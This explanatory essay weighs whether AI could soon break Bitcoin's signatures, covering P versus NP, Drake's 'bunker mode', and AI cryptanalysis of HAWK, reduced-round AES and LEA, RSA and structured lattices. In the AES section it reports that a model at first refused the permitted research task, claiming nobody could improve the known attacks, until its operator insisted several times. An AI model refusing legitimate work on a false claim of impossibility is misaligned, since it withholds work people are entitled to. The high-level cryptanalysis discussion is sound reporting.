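Nobody has proved that P and NP are different. In June 2026, before most of the year's AI results, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow predicted in Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* that he would not live to see a proof by people or machines. A proof has to rule out every fast algorithm, including ones that don't appear to search for anything. Fortnow's deliberately silly example is an algorithm that tests whether a social network contains k people who all know each other by computing a certain list of numbers from the network and checking whether two of them, in prime-numbered positions, differ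 by more than 1/k. This obviously fails, but a proof has to exclude it along with infinitely many others. A reader objected that a simple proof already excludes infinitely many algorithms by showing that none can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Another replied that ruling out algorithms is much easier when the proof doesn't have to account for a time limit.

AI has since solved many problems that looked out of reach in June, but it has not settled P versus NP. On 6 October OpenAI published 372 results from about 4,000 problems it had tried. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, noted that P ≠ NP was not among them, "surely not for lack of trying". Later that month the company refuted the exponential time hypothesis. As Root.cz pointed out in *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, this did not settle P versus NP either, because the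 new algorithm takes more than polynomial time. Expectations may have been changing by November. Forgacs reports that Claude proved an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP on 24 November, and that Aaronson said that month that a proof of P ≠ NP itself was not far off.

K33 warned that a proof that P does not equal NP would not guarantee Bitcoin's security, because someone could still find a faster algorithm for the particular problem Bitcoin uses. There are good mathematical reasons to take that possibility seriously, though bitcoin owners may well see such a proof as good news.

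### Why Sudoku is harder than Bitcoin

In 1972 Richard Karp showed that a fast algorithm for any one of 21 well-known problems in NP would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Such problems are called NP-complete, and researchers have since identified thousands more, including Sudoku on grids of any size. The proofs show how to translate any problem in NP into an NP-complete one, so someone with a fast Sudoku solver could turn the search for a private key into a huge Sudoku grid, solve it and read off the key.

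Although a fast way to solve every Sudoku would break Bitcoin, a fast way to find private keys probably wouldn't help solve Sudoku. Scientific American's *The Math Mystery That Connects Sudoku, Flight Schedules and Protein Folding* says the problems behind most encryption "aren't quite NP-complete themselves". K33's comparison illustrates the gap between checking an answer and finding one well, but it makes Bitcoin's problem look harder than it probably is.

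Most researchers doubt that finding a private key from its public key, known as the elliptic curve logarithm problem, is NP-complete, and it could turn out to be easy even if P ≠ NP. They doubt it because yes-or-no questions about the private key have short proofs for both answers. Each public key has exactly one private key in the allowed range, so revealing that key settles whether it is at least 2^255, for example. By contrast, a completed Sudoku grid proves that a puzzle has a solution, but nobody knows a kind of short proof that would always show that a puzzle has none. Problems with short proofs for both answers lie in NP and also in a class called co-NP. If even one NP-complete problem were in both classes, every problem in NP would have short proofs for its "no" answers, which most researchers think is false.

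In 1975 Vaughan Pratt showed that every prime has a short proof that it is prime, and a factor was already enough to prove that a number is not. Primality testing was therefore known to be in both NP and co-NP for 27 years before Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena found a polynomial-time test, which left P versus NP open. Factoring and the elliptic curve logarithm problem are also in both classes, but decades of work have not produced a polynomial-time method for either on ordinary computers. Being in both classes makes a fast algorithm more plausible but does not show that one exists. A large quantum computer could solve the logarithm problem, and so find private keys, in polynomial time, but nobody knows how it could do the same for an NP-complete problem such as Sudoku.

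Even a proof that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for elliptic curve logarithms would not show that Bitcoin is safe, because it would concern curves of ever-increasing size and Bitcoin uses one curve of 256 bits. An attack that took 2^(n/4) steps would still be exponential, but at 256 bits it would need only 2^64 steps. The imaginary machine that needs 11 billion years for today's best attack would finish this one in a fraction of a second. In *NSA*, a 2013 blog post, Aaronson described colleagues in cryptography excitedly discussing attacks of this sort, which a complexity theorist could easily dismiss because they still take exponential time.

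### Some hard cases are not enough

P ≠ NP is also a statement about worst cases. If it is true, every fast method for solving Sudoku fails on some grids, but perhaps only on very rare ones. Wallets choose their keys at random, so Bitcoin needs nearly all keys to be hard to find. Cryptographers call this average-case hardness, and nobody has derived it from P ≠ NP.

NP-complete problems can often be solved in practice. Companies routinely use software to solve large ones in scheduling and design, though Knuth remarked in 2014 that almost nothing was known about why the methods work as well as they do. Fortnow uses the name Optiland for the world that AI and other advances have created, in which people get most of the benefits of P = NP while their cryptography remains unbroken.

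Elliptic curves have some protection against hard cases being rare, because on any one curve either almost all private keys are hard to find or none are. If a program could find the private keys of just one in a thousand public keys on a curve, its user could find any particular private key k. Adding a random multiple rG of the curve's base point G to the public key gives another public key, whose private key is k + r. After about a thousand tries with different values of r, the program would probably find k + r, and subtracting r would give k. But some curves are much weaker than others, as Menezes, Okamoto and Vanstone's attack showed, and the argument applies only within a single curve.

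Decrypt was therefore wrong to write that Bitcoin's signatures "rest on" P versus NP. Lipton, in *P=NP and Bitcoin*, quoted a 2022 article that made a similar claim, calling Bitcoin's security "wholly dependent" on P and NP being different. The article also claimed that after a proof of P = NP, an attacker could breach Bitcoin as quickly as others could check it. P = NP would not guarantee this, since an attacker's algorithm could take n^16 steps and still be polynomial, while checking a key takes about 500 steps. Bitcoin's signatures depend on the much narrower assumption that nobody can solve the logarithm problem on secp256k1 with a feasible amount of computation. A proof that P = NP, or that P ≠ NP, could leave that question open.

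### Five possible worlds

P versus NP is more useful for working out what could replace Bitcoin's signatures. In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo described five possible worlds, all consistent with what mathematicians can prove, that differ in which kinds of hard problem exist. One kind is a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse for almost any randomly chosen input. SHA-256 is meant to behave like one. Public-key encryption, which lets strangers exchange secrets without first sharing a key, seems to need more than one-way functions.

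| World | What is true there | Public-key encryption | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, with a fast algorithm | impossible | impossible |
| Heuristica | P ≠ NP, but nobody can reliably produce hard cases | impossible | impossible |
| Pessiland | People can produce hard puzzles, but not together with their answers | impossible | impossible |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist | impossible | possible |
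| Cryptomania | One-way functions and public-key encryption both exist | possible | possible |

No signature scheme is safe in Pessiland, because a wallet needs a puzzle that it can already solve. The public key is the puzzle and the private key is its answer. Most cryptographers work on the assumption that we live in Cryptomania. A proof of P ≠ NP would rule out only Algorithmica, and no signature scheme would be safe in two of the four remaining worlds.

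The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), said in July that this was an ideal time for AI to get good at attacking cryptography, because the world was already replacing its older systems. He made an exception for the possibility that AI would undermine all the hard problems, or that we would turn out to live in Minicrypt. Minicrypt would be a disaster for private communication between strangers on the internet. Bitcoin would have an easier time, because its ledger is public and needs signatures rather than encryption, but its present signatures would almost certainly have to be replaced. They rely on elliptic curves, which people also use to agree on a secret over an open line. That kind of agreement could not be secure in Minicrypt, most likely because the logarithm problem would be easy, which would break Bitcoin's signatures too.

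Leslie Lamport's 1979 scheme shows how signatures could survive. Ann picks 256 pairs of random secret numbers and publishes the hash of each number. To sign a payment, she hashes it to get 256 binary digits, and for each digit she reveals one number from the matching pair, the left one for 0 and the right one for 1. Anyone can hash the revealed numbers and compare the results with the published list. To sign a different payment in Ann's name, a forger would need at least one number she has kept secret, which would mean reversing a hash. Ann can use each set of pairs only once. With 32-byte numbers, a signature is 8,192 bytes, compared with 64 for a Schnorr signature. Later hash-based schemes allow many signatures from one public key.

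A practical algorithm for P = NP would also break hash-based signatures. Given a hash, anyone can quickly check whether a proposed number produces it, so finding such a number is a problem in NP. Addresses that hide their public key would lose that protection, because a thief could search directly for a private key whose public key has the right hash, which is also easy to check. The algorithm would also find winning numbers for new blocks without trial and error, so mining would no longer protect the order of the ledger. If only the logarithm problem were easy, owners could still move their coins to hash-based signatures, but a practical algorithm for P = NP would leave them no secure signature scheme to use.

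## The case that AI could break Bitcoin's signatures soon, and the replies

A thief would need only a fast method for the elliptic curve logarithm problem, not something as broad as a practical algorithm for P = NP. In the two months before K33 reported no sign of a compromise, several prominent people in the digital currency business argued that AI might find such a method much sooner than owners expected.

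### Drake's warning of 7 October

Justin Drake is a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, which supports Ethereum, the second-largest digital currency. Ethereum uses the same signatures as Bitcoin, ECDSA on secp256k1. On 7 October 2026, the day after OpenAI published its 372 mathematical results, Drake wrote on X that it was reasonable to prepare for ECDSA to be broken before quantum computers could attack it, "in the worst case in months not years".

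Drake was warning of a practical break. According to The Block's *Ethereum researcher Justin Drake calls for 'bunker mode' planning* (2026), he meant recovering a private key quickly, for example within a week, on existing hardware such as a large group of graphics chips.

Justin Drake's post said that AI could break elliptic curves within months only as a worst case, but Protos' *Initiate 'bunker mode' to protect crypto from AI, says Justin Drake* described this as his prediction.

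Drake thinks elliptic curves are especially vulnerable because they have so much structure. Designers of hash functions try to remove every pattern from the data, but an elliptic curve has to keep its structure because signatures only work if its points add up by fixed rules. Crypto Valley Journal's *Ethereum researcher warns AI could break crypto encryption* lists Schoof's algorithm, the Frobenius map and pairings as the parts of the theory he had in mind.

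Schoof's algorithm is a good example of what Drake fears, because finding the right mathematical structure made an infeasible calculation routine. Bitcoin's curve has far too many points to count one by one, but in 1985 René Schoof published a way to find the exact number of points on such a curve in polynomial time. He used the Frobenius map, which raises a point's coordinates to a fixed power. But the count doesn't reveal any private keys, and the Frobenius map leaves every public key on Bitcoin's curve unchanged. Mathematicians have known all three of Drake's examples for decades, and nobody has published a way to use them to attack secp256k1.

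Drake also pointed to beliefs about how hard certain problems are that had just turned out to be false. One was the long-held 3SUM conjecture, that finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of n numbers takes about n² steps. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026), published on 5 October, gives a faster method, developed from a proof by an Anthropic model. The result supports Drake's point that experts can be wrong about what is hard, but the new method still takes about n^1.9992 steps. For a list of a trillion numbers, that saves about 2% of the work, and only if each step takes no more computation than before.

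OpenAI's results also overturned the belief that multiplying two n-digit numbers takes at least about n log n steps. Aaronson wrote on 9 October that he knew of no direct practical implications of any of the results. He gave the example of a new method for Fourier transforms, a standard tool for fast multiplication. The method replaces log n with log n to the power 0.9999999999999. A break by Drake's definition would require improving on the best attack by a vastly larger factor.

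Drake's most speculative idea was that there might be a classical version of Shor's algorithm, the quantum method for finding private keys. He cited Ewin Tang, who in 2018 found a classical algorithm that matched a well-known quantum one for recommending products to customers. Shor published his algorithm in 1994, and nobody has published a classical counterpart.

Crypto Valley Journal contrasted the threat from quantum computers with the threat from a classical shortcut. A quantum attacker already has a method but would need a machine with nearly 500,000 physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. Google's Willow chip has 105, and people can watch that number rise. An attacker using a classical shortcut would already have the machines and would lack only the idea, so owners might get no warning. It seems to me a mistake to wait for evidence before addressing this threat, even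 for someone who thinks a break is unlikely.

### Bunker mode

Drake called his proposal "bunker mode". Owners would move their coins to fresh addresses whose public keys have never appeared on the ledger, and leave them there. An owner who has to make a payment would immediately send the remaining balance to another fresh address. The plan needs no new cryptography, and an owner can derive all the addresses from one backup phrase. Drake wanted the largest and most experienced holders to go first. He also called on Binance, Bitbank, Robinhood, Bitfinex and Tether to consider stronger protection for the reserves they keep offline.

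The bunker is suited to the slow break Drake described, in which a thief needs about a week for each key. If an attack took only minutes, the bunker would protect only the coins that stayed in it. Drake accepts that moving coins out safely would require what he calls "post-AI cryptography", which he would prefer to base on hash functions. Bitcoin owners would also have to avoid Taproot addresses, since these don't hide the public key.

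Protos dismissed the plan as well-known good practice. Satoshi Nakamoto had recommended using a new key pair for every transaction in October 2008, but for privacy, and the millions of bitcoin in reused addresses show that many owners ignored the advice. Bunker mode would make little difference to careful Bitcoin users, since most wallets already send the change from a payment to a new address. Ethereum users would have to adjust more, because they normally keep using one account.

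Drake thought that owners of fewer than 50 BTC already had some protection, which he called "Satoshi's shield". By his count, Satoshi left 50 BTC at each of around 20,000 addresses with exposed public keys, and thieves would go for those first. The total of about a million BTC fits other analysts' estimates. But the shield wouldn't protect the value of small owners' coins. If someone started emptying Satoshi's addresses, everyone would know that the signatures had failed, and the price would fall.

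Drake's employer stands to gain from the warning, because Ethereum's draft plans already move towards hash-based signatures and fear about elliptic curves makes Ethereum look better prepared than Bitcoin. The employer also has plenty to lose because, as Gândul's *Peste timp va putea AI să spargă portofelele Bitcoin?* pointed out, every Ethereum account that has ever sent a transaction has revealed its public key.

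### Fifty years of mathematics

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded Ethereum, answered Drake within a day. He agreed that the risk was real and extended the concern to lattices, the basis of the main post-quantum standards. According to CoinGape's *Vitalik Buterin Warns AI Could Weaken Crypto Security in 2 Years*, he asked whether both elliptic curves and lattices might have "skeletons in the closet" that people weren't clever enough to find but AI soon would be.

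Drake wondered whether Bitcoin's signatures, at roughly 64 bytes, were too good to be true. He had RSA in mind as a precedent, because its keys have to be nearly 400 bytes long instead of 64. In 1975 John Pollard published a method that can factor an n-bit RSA number in about 2^(n/4) steps. If nobody had improved on it, a 512-bit (64-byte) number would offer 128 bits of security, the same as Bitcoin's curve. But around 1990 mathematicians developed the number field sieve, which is so much faster that a team factored a 512-bit number in 1999. An RSA key now needs about 3,072 bits, or 384 bytes, for 128 bits of security.

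Buterin argued that if AI brought 50 years of mathematics in two years, an improvement of that size against lattices was quite plausible. Before the US agencies' warning of 2 December, he told Bloomberg, "We're going to get 50 years of math in five years". By then his forecast was no longer conditional, but the predicted pace had fallen from 25 times normal to ten, and neither figure is a measurement.

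The bigger difficulty is that nobody knows whether 50 more years of mathematics would produce the shortcut a thief would need. Researchers first proposed using elliptic curves in cryptography in 1985, and four decades of human work have not produced one. The number field sieve works because many whole numbers split into small primes, and nobody has published a useful equivalent for points on a curve like Bitcoin's.

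Buterin was also the most persuasive critic of a hasty response. The Block's *'Don't rush anything'* (2026) reported his advice to use fresh addresses where that was easy, but not to scramble to move funds. He said he had lost more to botched migrations than to hacks. An owner who miscopies a backup phrase is certain to lose the coins, while the mathematical attack is only a possibility. Drake had warned against panic too, so the two disagreed less about what to do than the headlines suggested. But Buterin expects that sometime in 2027, keeping Ethereum's present cryptography will become riskier than adopting newer, less tested systems.

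### From a stolen key to a price of zero

Chamath Palihapitiya, founder of the venture capital firm Social Capital, extended the argument to bitcoin's price. "I think eventually it gets hacked and then it goes to zero," he said on a podcast in October, according to Hindustan Times. People in the industry took notice because he had long promoted bitcoin and predicted it would reach $1 million. In the last week of November he published an essay titled "Will Bitcoin inevitably go to zero?"

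Like Drake and Buterin, he first argues that AI may soon make impractical attacks practical. Unlike thieves who rob a single exchange, thieves who can compute private keys could drain wallets all over the network. His second step is that investors would probably sell as soon as they realised this was possible, long before thieves had taken most of the coins.

That second step is convincing. But "eventually" could mean any time, and the price need not fall to zero if Bitcoin's developers replace the signatures before anyone breaks them. José Maria Macedo, co-founder of the blockchain venture firm Delphi Digital, made a more defensible claim at the start of December when he called the danger a "very big tail risk", meaning an unlikely event with very large losses.

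Several of Bitcoin's best-known supporters had objected in November, including Samson Mow, head of the Bitcoin company JAN3. All of them had money or a business at stake. BTC-ECHO quotes Adam Back, head of the Bitcoin technology company Blockstream, as saying AI is not magic. He's right that no AI can find a shortcut that doesn't exist, but Palihapitiya's argument only requires one that people have missed, and AI had just found several of those elsewhere in mathematics.

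Michael Saylor replied that if AI breaks encryption, all digital commerce is in danger. Saylor chairs Strategy, which held more than 762,000 BTC in the spring of 2026, according to eventhorizoniq's *nine minutes*. That is nearly 4% of all bitcoin. His reply may be true, but it isn't evidence of how likely a break is, and bitcoin owners would still be worse off than most. A bank can replace its security system without changing its customers' balances, and it can often reverse a fraudulent payment.

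### What Aaronson said the laboratories had

Drake and Buterin based their arguments about what AI might find next on published mathematics. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, instead relayed what he had heard about discoveries AI had already made. On 25 November, two days before K33's note, he wrote on his blog that he was "virtually certain" that OpenAI, Anthropic or both were holding back one or more cryptographic "bombshells". He expected some of the new algorithms to break systems in use.

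Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos* (2026) lists the caveats he attached to this. The day before, he had mentioned rumours that a laboratory had a fast way to factor large numbers. He later added that this was only a rumour, and that what he considered nearly certain fell far short of fast factoring. In the post of 25 November he said he was much less confident about what the findings were. On 27 November he wrote that he now had specific information about a theoretical advance that the laboratories would soon publish, and that it posed no imminent danger to systems in use. He had no details of the more alarming rumours but felt obliged to take them seriously. He told readers who were worried about their bitcoin wallets to look for rumours elsewhere.

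Social media posts left out most of the caveats. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, later judged that much of the early talk looked like a misreading of Aaronson. But some of it came from other people. CryptoPotato's *Scott Aaronson Is 'Virtually Certain' OpenAI or Anthropic Has Cryptography 'Bombshells'* reported that Charles Guillemet, technology chief of Ledger, which sells devices that store private keys, had heard of three possible breakthroughs, in factoring, lattices and elliptic curves. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Wants New Cryptography After Anthropic's Lattice Papers* reported that Matt Corallo, who contributes to Bitcoin's main software, called the rumoured advance "probably a nothingburger". He still suggested preparing alternatives such as hash-based systems.

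Later announcements supported Aaronson's claims. On 30 November Anthropic published theoretical papers on lattices that matched the description he had given three days earlier. In December the two laboratories confirmed that they had also found weaknesses and were keeping the details secret. Neither has said that it can compute a Bitcoin private key.

### Does success in mathematics carry over?

Drake, Buterin and Palihapitiya all assume that if AI quickly solves open problems in mathematics, it will also make quick progress against the hardness assumptions behind cryptography. The best measure of how quickly AI is solving open problems is a count in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), published on 2 December. The analysis ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and checks which have been solved. AI, or people working with it, solved 32 of the top 100 in the previous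 six months, more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in a single year was four.

Counterexamples, which some mathematicians regard as an easier kind of result, made up only a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found a similar share, 21%, among OpenAI's October results, and estimated that each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing. At that price a laboratory can afford to attack the same problem many times.

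These numbers weaken the usual reason for trusting Bitcoin's signatures. Cryptographers believe the elliptic curve logarithm problem is hard because capable people have tried to solve it for decades and failed. Capable people had also failed for decades at many of the 32 problems, so their failure on elliptic curves is weaker evidence than it was at the start of 2026.

The count does not, however, imply a one-in-three chance that elliptic-curve cryptography will be broken in the next six months. A mathematician can settle most open problems by either proving or refuting a statement, but an attacker succeeds only if a shortcut exists, however good the AI is. Nobody can expect a quick proof that there is no shortcut, because ruling out every polynomial-time method would also prove that P ≠ NP. If the problem is hard, AI could keep failing at it for years while solving other open problems. How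 often papers mention a problem is also a poor guide to how much it resembles an attack on a cipher.

Yehuda Lindell, a cryptographer at the exchange Coinbase, replied before December that there was "no evidence whatsoever" that the assumptions were close to failing. Coinbase earns fees when people trade digital currencies, so he too has a stake in the industry. He was right about the public evidence on elliptic curves. Drake could agree and still want to prepare, since there might be no sign of a classical shortcut until somebody used it.

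AI's work on cryptography would be more direct evidence. The cryptographer Matthew Green wrote in July, in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), that models could already combine known attacks into new ones and extend them, though this wasn't yet superintelligent codebreaking. He thought the bottleneck was checking whether a model's apparent discovery was real. That would slow someone attacking elliptic curves less than it would slow most researchers, because a proposed private key is easy to check.

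Failures would be informative too, but the laboratories have published little about them. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) noted that OpenAI has not said which of its roughly 4,000 problems its agents failed to solve.

### Where the two sides disagree about facts

Much of the argument comes down to four questions:

1. Does secp256k1 have structure that an ordinary computer could exploit? Drake suspects that it might. His critics point out that nobody has found any that helps much, and neither side has a proof.
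2. How much work would a shortcut save at 256 bits? An improvement like the one for 3SUM would leave Bitcoin untouched, while one like the number field sieve could force it to change its signatures.
3. How hard have the laboratories' models already tried? On 30 November a group of more than 20 cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, urged the laboratories to publish what they had attempted, which systems resisted and how much effort they had spent. A long record of serious failures on elliptic curves would support Lindell.
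4. Would a break come in stages? Researchers improved their attacks on RSA in public over many years, so its users had time to adopt longer keys. Bitcoin's owners would have no such time if the first person to find a fast method kept it secret and used it.

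## What AI has achieved against other cryptographic systems

People had been using AI models to attack ciphers for months before K33's note of 27 November. Their results are the most direct evidence that skill in mathematics carries over to codebreaking, though mostly against designs that were new or deliberately weakened.

*On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026), a conference talk from August, distinguishes two ways of using AI against ciphers. In the older one, researchers train a neural network on samples of encrypted data and test whether it can recover the key. In the newer one, a language model studies a cipher's design and looks for a mathematical flaw, much as a human cryptographer would. Some confident predictions failed because they considered only the older approach. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) corrects one of them. Its author had argued in 2025 that AI would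 never attack the mathematics of encryption, mainly because a network can't learn anything useful from well-encrypted data. The point about well-encrypted data still holds, but by July language models had succeeded with the newer approach.

### HAWK

HAWK is a lattice-based signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. It was a candidate for a future standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). On 14 May, NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) listed it among the schemes remaining after another 18 months of evaluation.

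A HAWK public key describes a lattice in disguised form, and anyone who can undo the disguise can sign. A year earlier, van Gent and Pulles (2025) had proved that an attacker who knew a certain kind of extra symmetry in the lattice could undo the disguise with about half as many bits of work. Nobody knew of such a symmetry, and van Gent and Pulles took their result as support for HAWK's revised security assumptions.

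Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model available only to vetted organisations, found a cryptographic weakness. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) reports that the work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in computing. Several copies of the model worked together. One rejected the decisive idea as infeasible, another found a way to use it, and they exchanged messages until they agreed. The researcher in charge knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave practical advice, such as how to keep track of ideas.

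Anthropic says the expected work for the smallest version, HAWK-256, fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Straznickas and Weis (2026), in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, put the starting point at 2^62. They also ran the attack on two HAWK-256 public keys and recovered a working private key for each in a few hours on one server.

HAWK's designers published HAWK-256 only as a practice target. For the two versions meant for use, Straznickas and Weis proved that an attack needs at most 2^108 steps instead of 2^150, and at most 2^182 instead of 2^288. Their rougher estimates, which follow the designers' own method, are about 2^81 and 2^147, which roughly halve the original exponents. They did not try to break either version, and Anthropic considers both impractical to attack.

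The loss still ended HAWK's candidacy. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme on 29 July, a day after the announcement. Doubling the parameters would have restored its strength, but they said HAWK would then no longer be competitive. An anonymous paper dated 17 July had described a weaker attack using a different method, which a cryptographer later attributed to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The designers were still checking that attack in July, but it suggests that Anthropic's result was not just one company's luck.

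HAWK is the best example so far of what Drake fears about mathematical structure. An overlooked symmetry that did the same to secp256k1 would cut its security from 128 bits to 64, which could make it breakable in practice. But Mythos had an unusually good lead. Van Gent and Pulles had already proved how much the right symmetry would help an attacker, and NIST had asked in its report for more work on that part of HAWK. Nobody has published a comparable lead for secp256k1.

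### Ciphers with rounds removed

Anthropic's other main result of 28 July concerns AES, a cipher that protects much of the world's internet traffic and stored data. Bitcoin's signatures don't use it. AES scrambles data with a shared secret key in repeated rounds of operations, ten in the version with 128-bit keys. Cryptographers often attack versions with fewer rounds to gauge the full cipher's safety margin.

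Anthropic reported attacks on shortened versions of three ciphers. The "chosen messages" in the table are messages that the attacker must get the key's owner to encrypt.

| Cipher | Rounds attacked | Best earlier attack | Attack found by Mythos |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 | 7 of 10 | 2^105 chosen messages, 2^99 steps | 2^105 chosen messages, about 2^89 to 2^91 steps |
| LEA | 13 of 24 | 2^98 message pairs, 2^86 steps | under 2^30 messages, under an hour on a desktop computer |
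| Serpent-128 | 6 of 32 | over 2^70 message pairs, 2^90 decryptions | practical, but without published figures |

Anthropic describes the AES attack as 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, from 2013. That comparison leaves out the biggest obstacle, the number of chosen messages required. In *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, Nasr and Carlini sped up an existing attack, but their version still needs about 4 × 10^31 messages, as many as the original. They also developed a variant that balances messages against computation. By that measure, the improvement is about 2.7 bits, or a factor of six or seven, according to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption*.

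Mythos at first refused to try, saying that nobody could improve on the known attacks on AES. Its operator had to tell it several times to look for something worth publishing. It found the main idea three days later and finished the attack after a few more days, again for roughly $100,000. Two researchers then spent nearly a month checking it. The attack is too large for anyone to run, so they tested its parts and ran a complete version only on a toy cipher with a 24-bit key. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026) points out that the model did not decide to study AES or publish a result. It did most of the inventing, but people chose the target and kept it working.

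The result on LEA, an internationally standardised cipher for small devices, is more impressive, though fewer people noticed it. It turned an attack that nobody could have run into one that takes less than an hour on a desktop. The attack applies to a version with 11 fewer rounds than the full cipher, and Anthropic was still working out the details when it announced the result. The company also reported gains of less than tenfold against several other designs, including SHA-1, an obsolete relative of SHA-256, the hash function that Bitcoin miners use. It reported no results against SHA-256.

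AI has broken some full-strength ciphers as well as weakened ones. On 20 July, researchers from Anthropic and several universities released CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 codebreaking tasks. The Hacker News reports that five models each broke between 65% and 86% of the easier schemes, and between six and twelve full-strength schemes in the next tier. Two Claude models independently found a way to recover the full 128-bit key of the encryption design SpoC after two queries to the system under attack. Another model found an error in the published security proof of the KINDI scheme and turned it into a working attack. Neither design became a standard in use, and both have had far less scrutiny than AES and elliptic curves.

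### Cheaper attacks on RSA

AI has mostly made known attacks on RSA easier to carry out. From 2020 until September 2026, the public record for factoring an RSA challenge number was 829 bits. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reported that Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition reached 862 bits on 3 September with its coding agent, Devin. Stephen Weis of Anthropic, who also worked on the HAWK attack, reached 896 bits on 19 September with Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to graphics chips and ran it on idle machines. Thoughtworks' *Anthropic's cryptography papers* mentions a ten-day factoring job, apparently the 896-bit one, that an Anthropic researcher ran with Claude and spare chips.

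These records came from better engineering and spare hardware rather than new mathematics. Such gains are dangerous for a system that is already close to breakable, and Weis said that many organisations with large stocks of graphics chips could now attack 1,024-bit RSA keys. Bitcoin has a much larger security margin, because software that ran a thousand times faster would remove only about 10 of secp256k1's 128 bits of security.

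Google DeepMind's agents found two weaknesses in legacy 1,024-bit RSA in early November. Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026) reported that the work took weeks and that human experts guided it. One weakness lets an attacker bypass older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns factoring 1,024-bit keys in bulk. Keys of that length remain in use mainly in old systems, since current standards require at least 2,048 bits. Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* describes a 23 November paper in which researchers used AI to make a quantum attack on the longer keys more efficient, but nobody has a quantum computer that could run it.

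### The lattice papers of 30 November

K33's analysts could have known about all of these results when they wrote their note. Three days later Anthropic published its most ambitious work on cryptography, after a weekend of alarm that the company had partly caused. On Sunday 29 November Weis posted a link to the website of a new group, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, which said cryptographers were preparing to respond to a significant incident. Weis then said the group was independent and the post was not an announcement, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). By then many people suspected that Anthropic had broken the encryption that protects the internet.

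Charles Hoskinson, who founded the digital currency Cardano, said he had been briefed and posted a hash of the main paper's title. A hash hides text only if people can't guess it, and by early Monday someone had recovered the title, according to thezvi.

That evening Anthropic published four papers on lattices, with results that unreleased Claude models had found. The main paper concerns the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the two lattice-based post-quantum standards. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures.

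Both standards rely on a problem called learning with errors. Suppose Ann picks two secret numbers, x and y, and publishes equations such as 3x + 5y ≈ 41 and 7x + 2y ≈ 36, each slightly wrong. If the equations were exact, anyone could find x and y with school algebra. The errors make this method fail because every step makes them bigger. Nobody knows a fast way to find the secrets when there are hundreds of unknowns and the arithmetic keeps only remainders. The problem is equivalent to finding a nearby point in a lattice with hundreds of dimensions.

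The coefficients, such as the 3 and the 5, take up a lot of space. The smallest version of ML-KEM would need a 512-by-512 table of 262,144 coefficients. To save space and time, its designers build the table from four blocks of 256 numbers and use a fixed pattern to fill in the rest. Cryptographers call a lattice built this way structured. In an unstructured lattice, every number is independent, which makes the system slower and its keys larger but gives an attacker no pattern to exploit.

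Anthropic's algorithm exploits the pattern and needs a quantum computer. Its running time is quasi-polynomial in the block size n, so it grows faster than any fixed power of n but much more slowly than an exponential. For example, when n goes from 256 to 1,024, the quasi-polynomial function n^(log₂ n) rises from 2^64 to 2^100, while the exponential 2^(n/2) rises from 2^128 to 2^512. Anthropic's algorithm is vastly slower than n^(log₂ n) at the block sizes in use, but its running time grows in a similar way, so it must eventually become faster than any exponential attack as n increases.

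### A galactic algorithm

The Cryptography Incident Review Group consisted of 21 researchers from MIT, Stanford and elsewhere. Anthropic had shown its results to several of them on 16 November. The group published a first assessment on the same day as the papers, concluding that the attack "falls far short of compromising the current NIST standards".

According to the group's figures, reported in IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie*, even 2^1000 quantum operations (a 302-digit number) would not come close to breaking the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The best earlier attacks need far less work than that but are still far from feasible.

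The group called this scale "galactic", a word computer scientists use for algorithms that beat their rivals only on problems too large to come up in practice. The group's figure counts operations, whereas NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) said the computer would need 2^1000 quantum bits, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The attack is infeasible at today's key sizes by either measure.

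The group was more concerned about how security grows with key size. Designers normally respond to better attacks with larger keys, but enlarging the blocks of a structured lattice would now add much less protection against quantum computers than they had expected. ML-KEM and ML-DSA avoid this problem because their stronger versions add more blocks and keep each one at 256 numbers. But the group expects people to improve the algorithm soon, and it doesn't know whether that will ever make the real standards easier to attack.

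The Block's *A complete nothingburger* (2026) took its title from Mert Mumtaz, who runs the digital currency company Helius and dismissed the work before and after its release. He was right that it put nobody's data or coins in danger. However, Anthropic itself said the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, although it still considers ML-KEM and ML-DSA among the strongest systems available.

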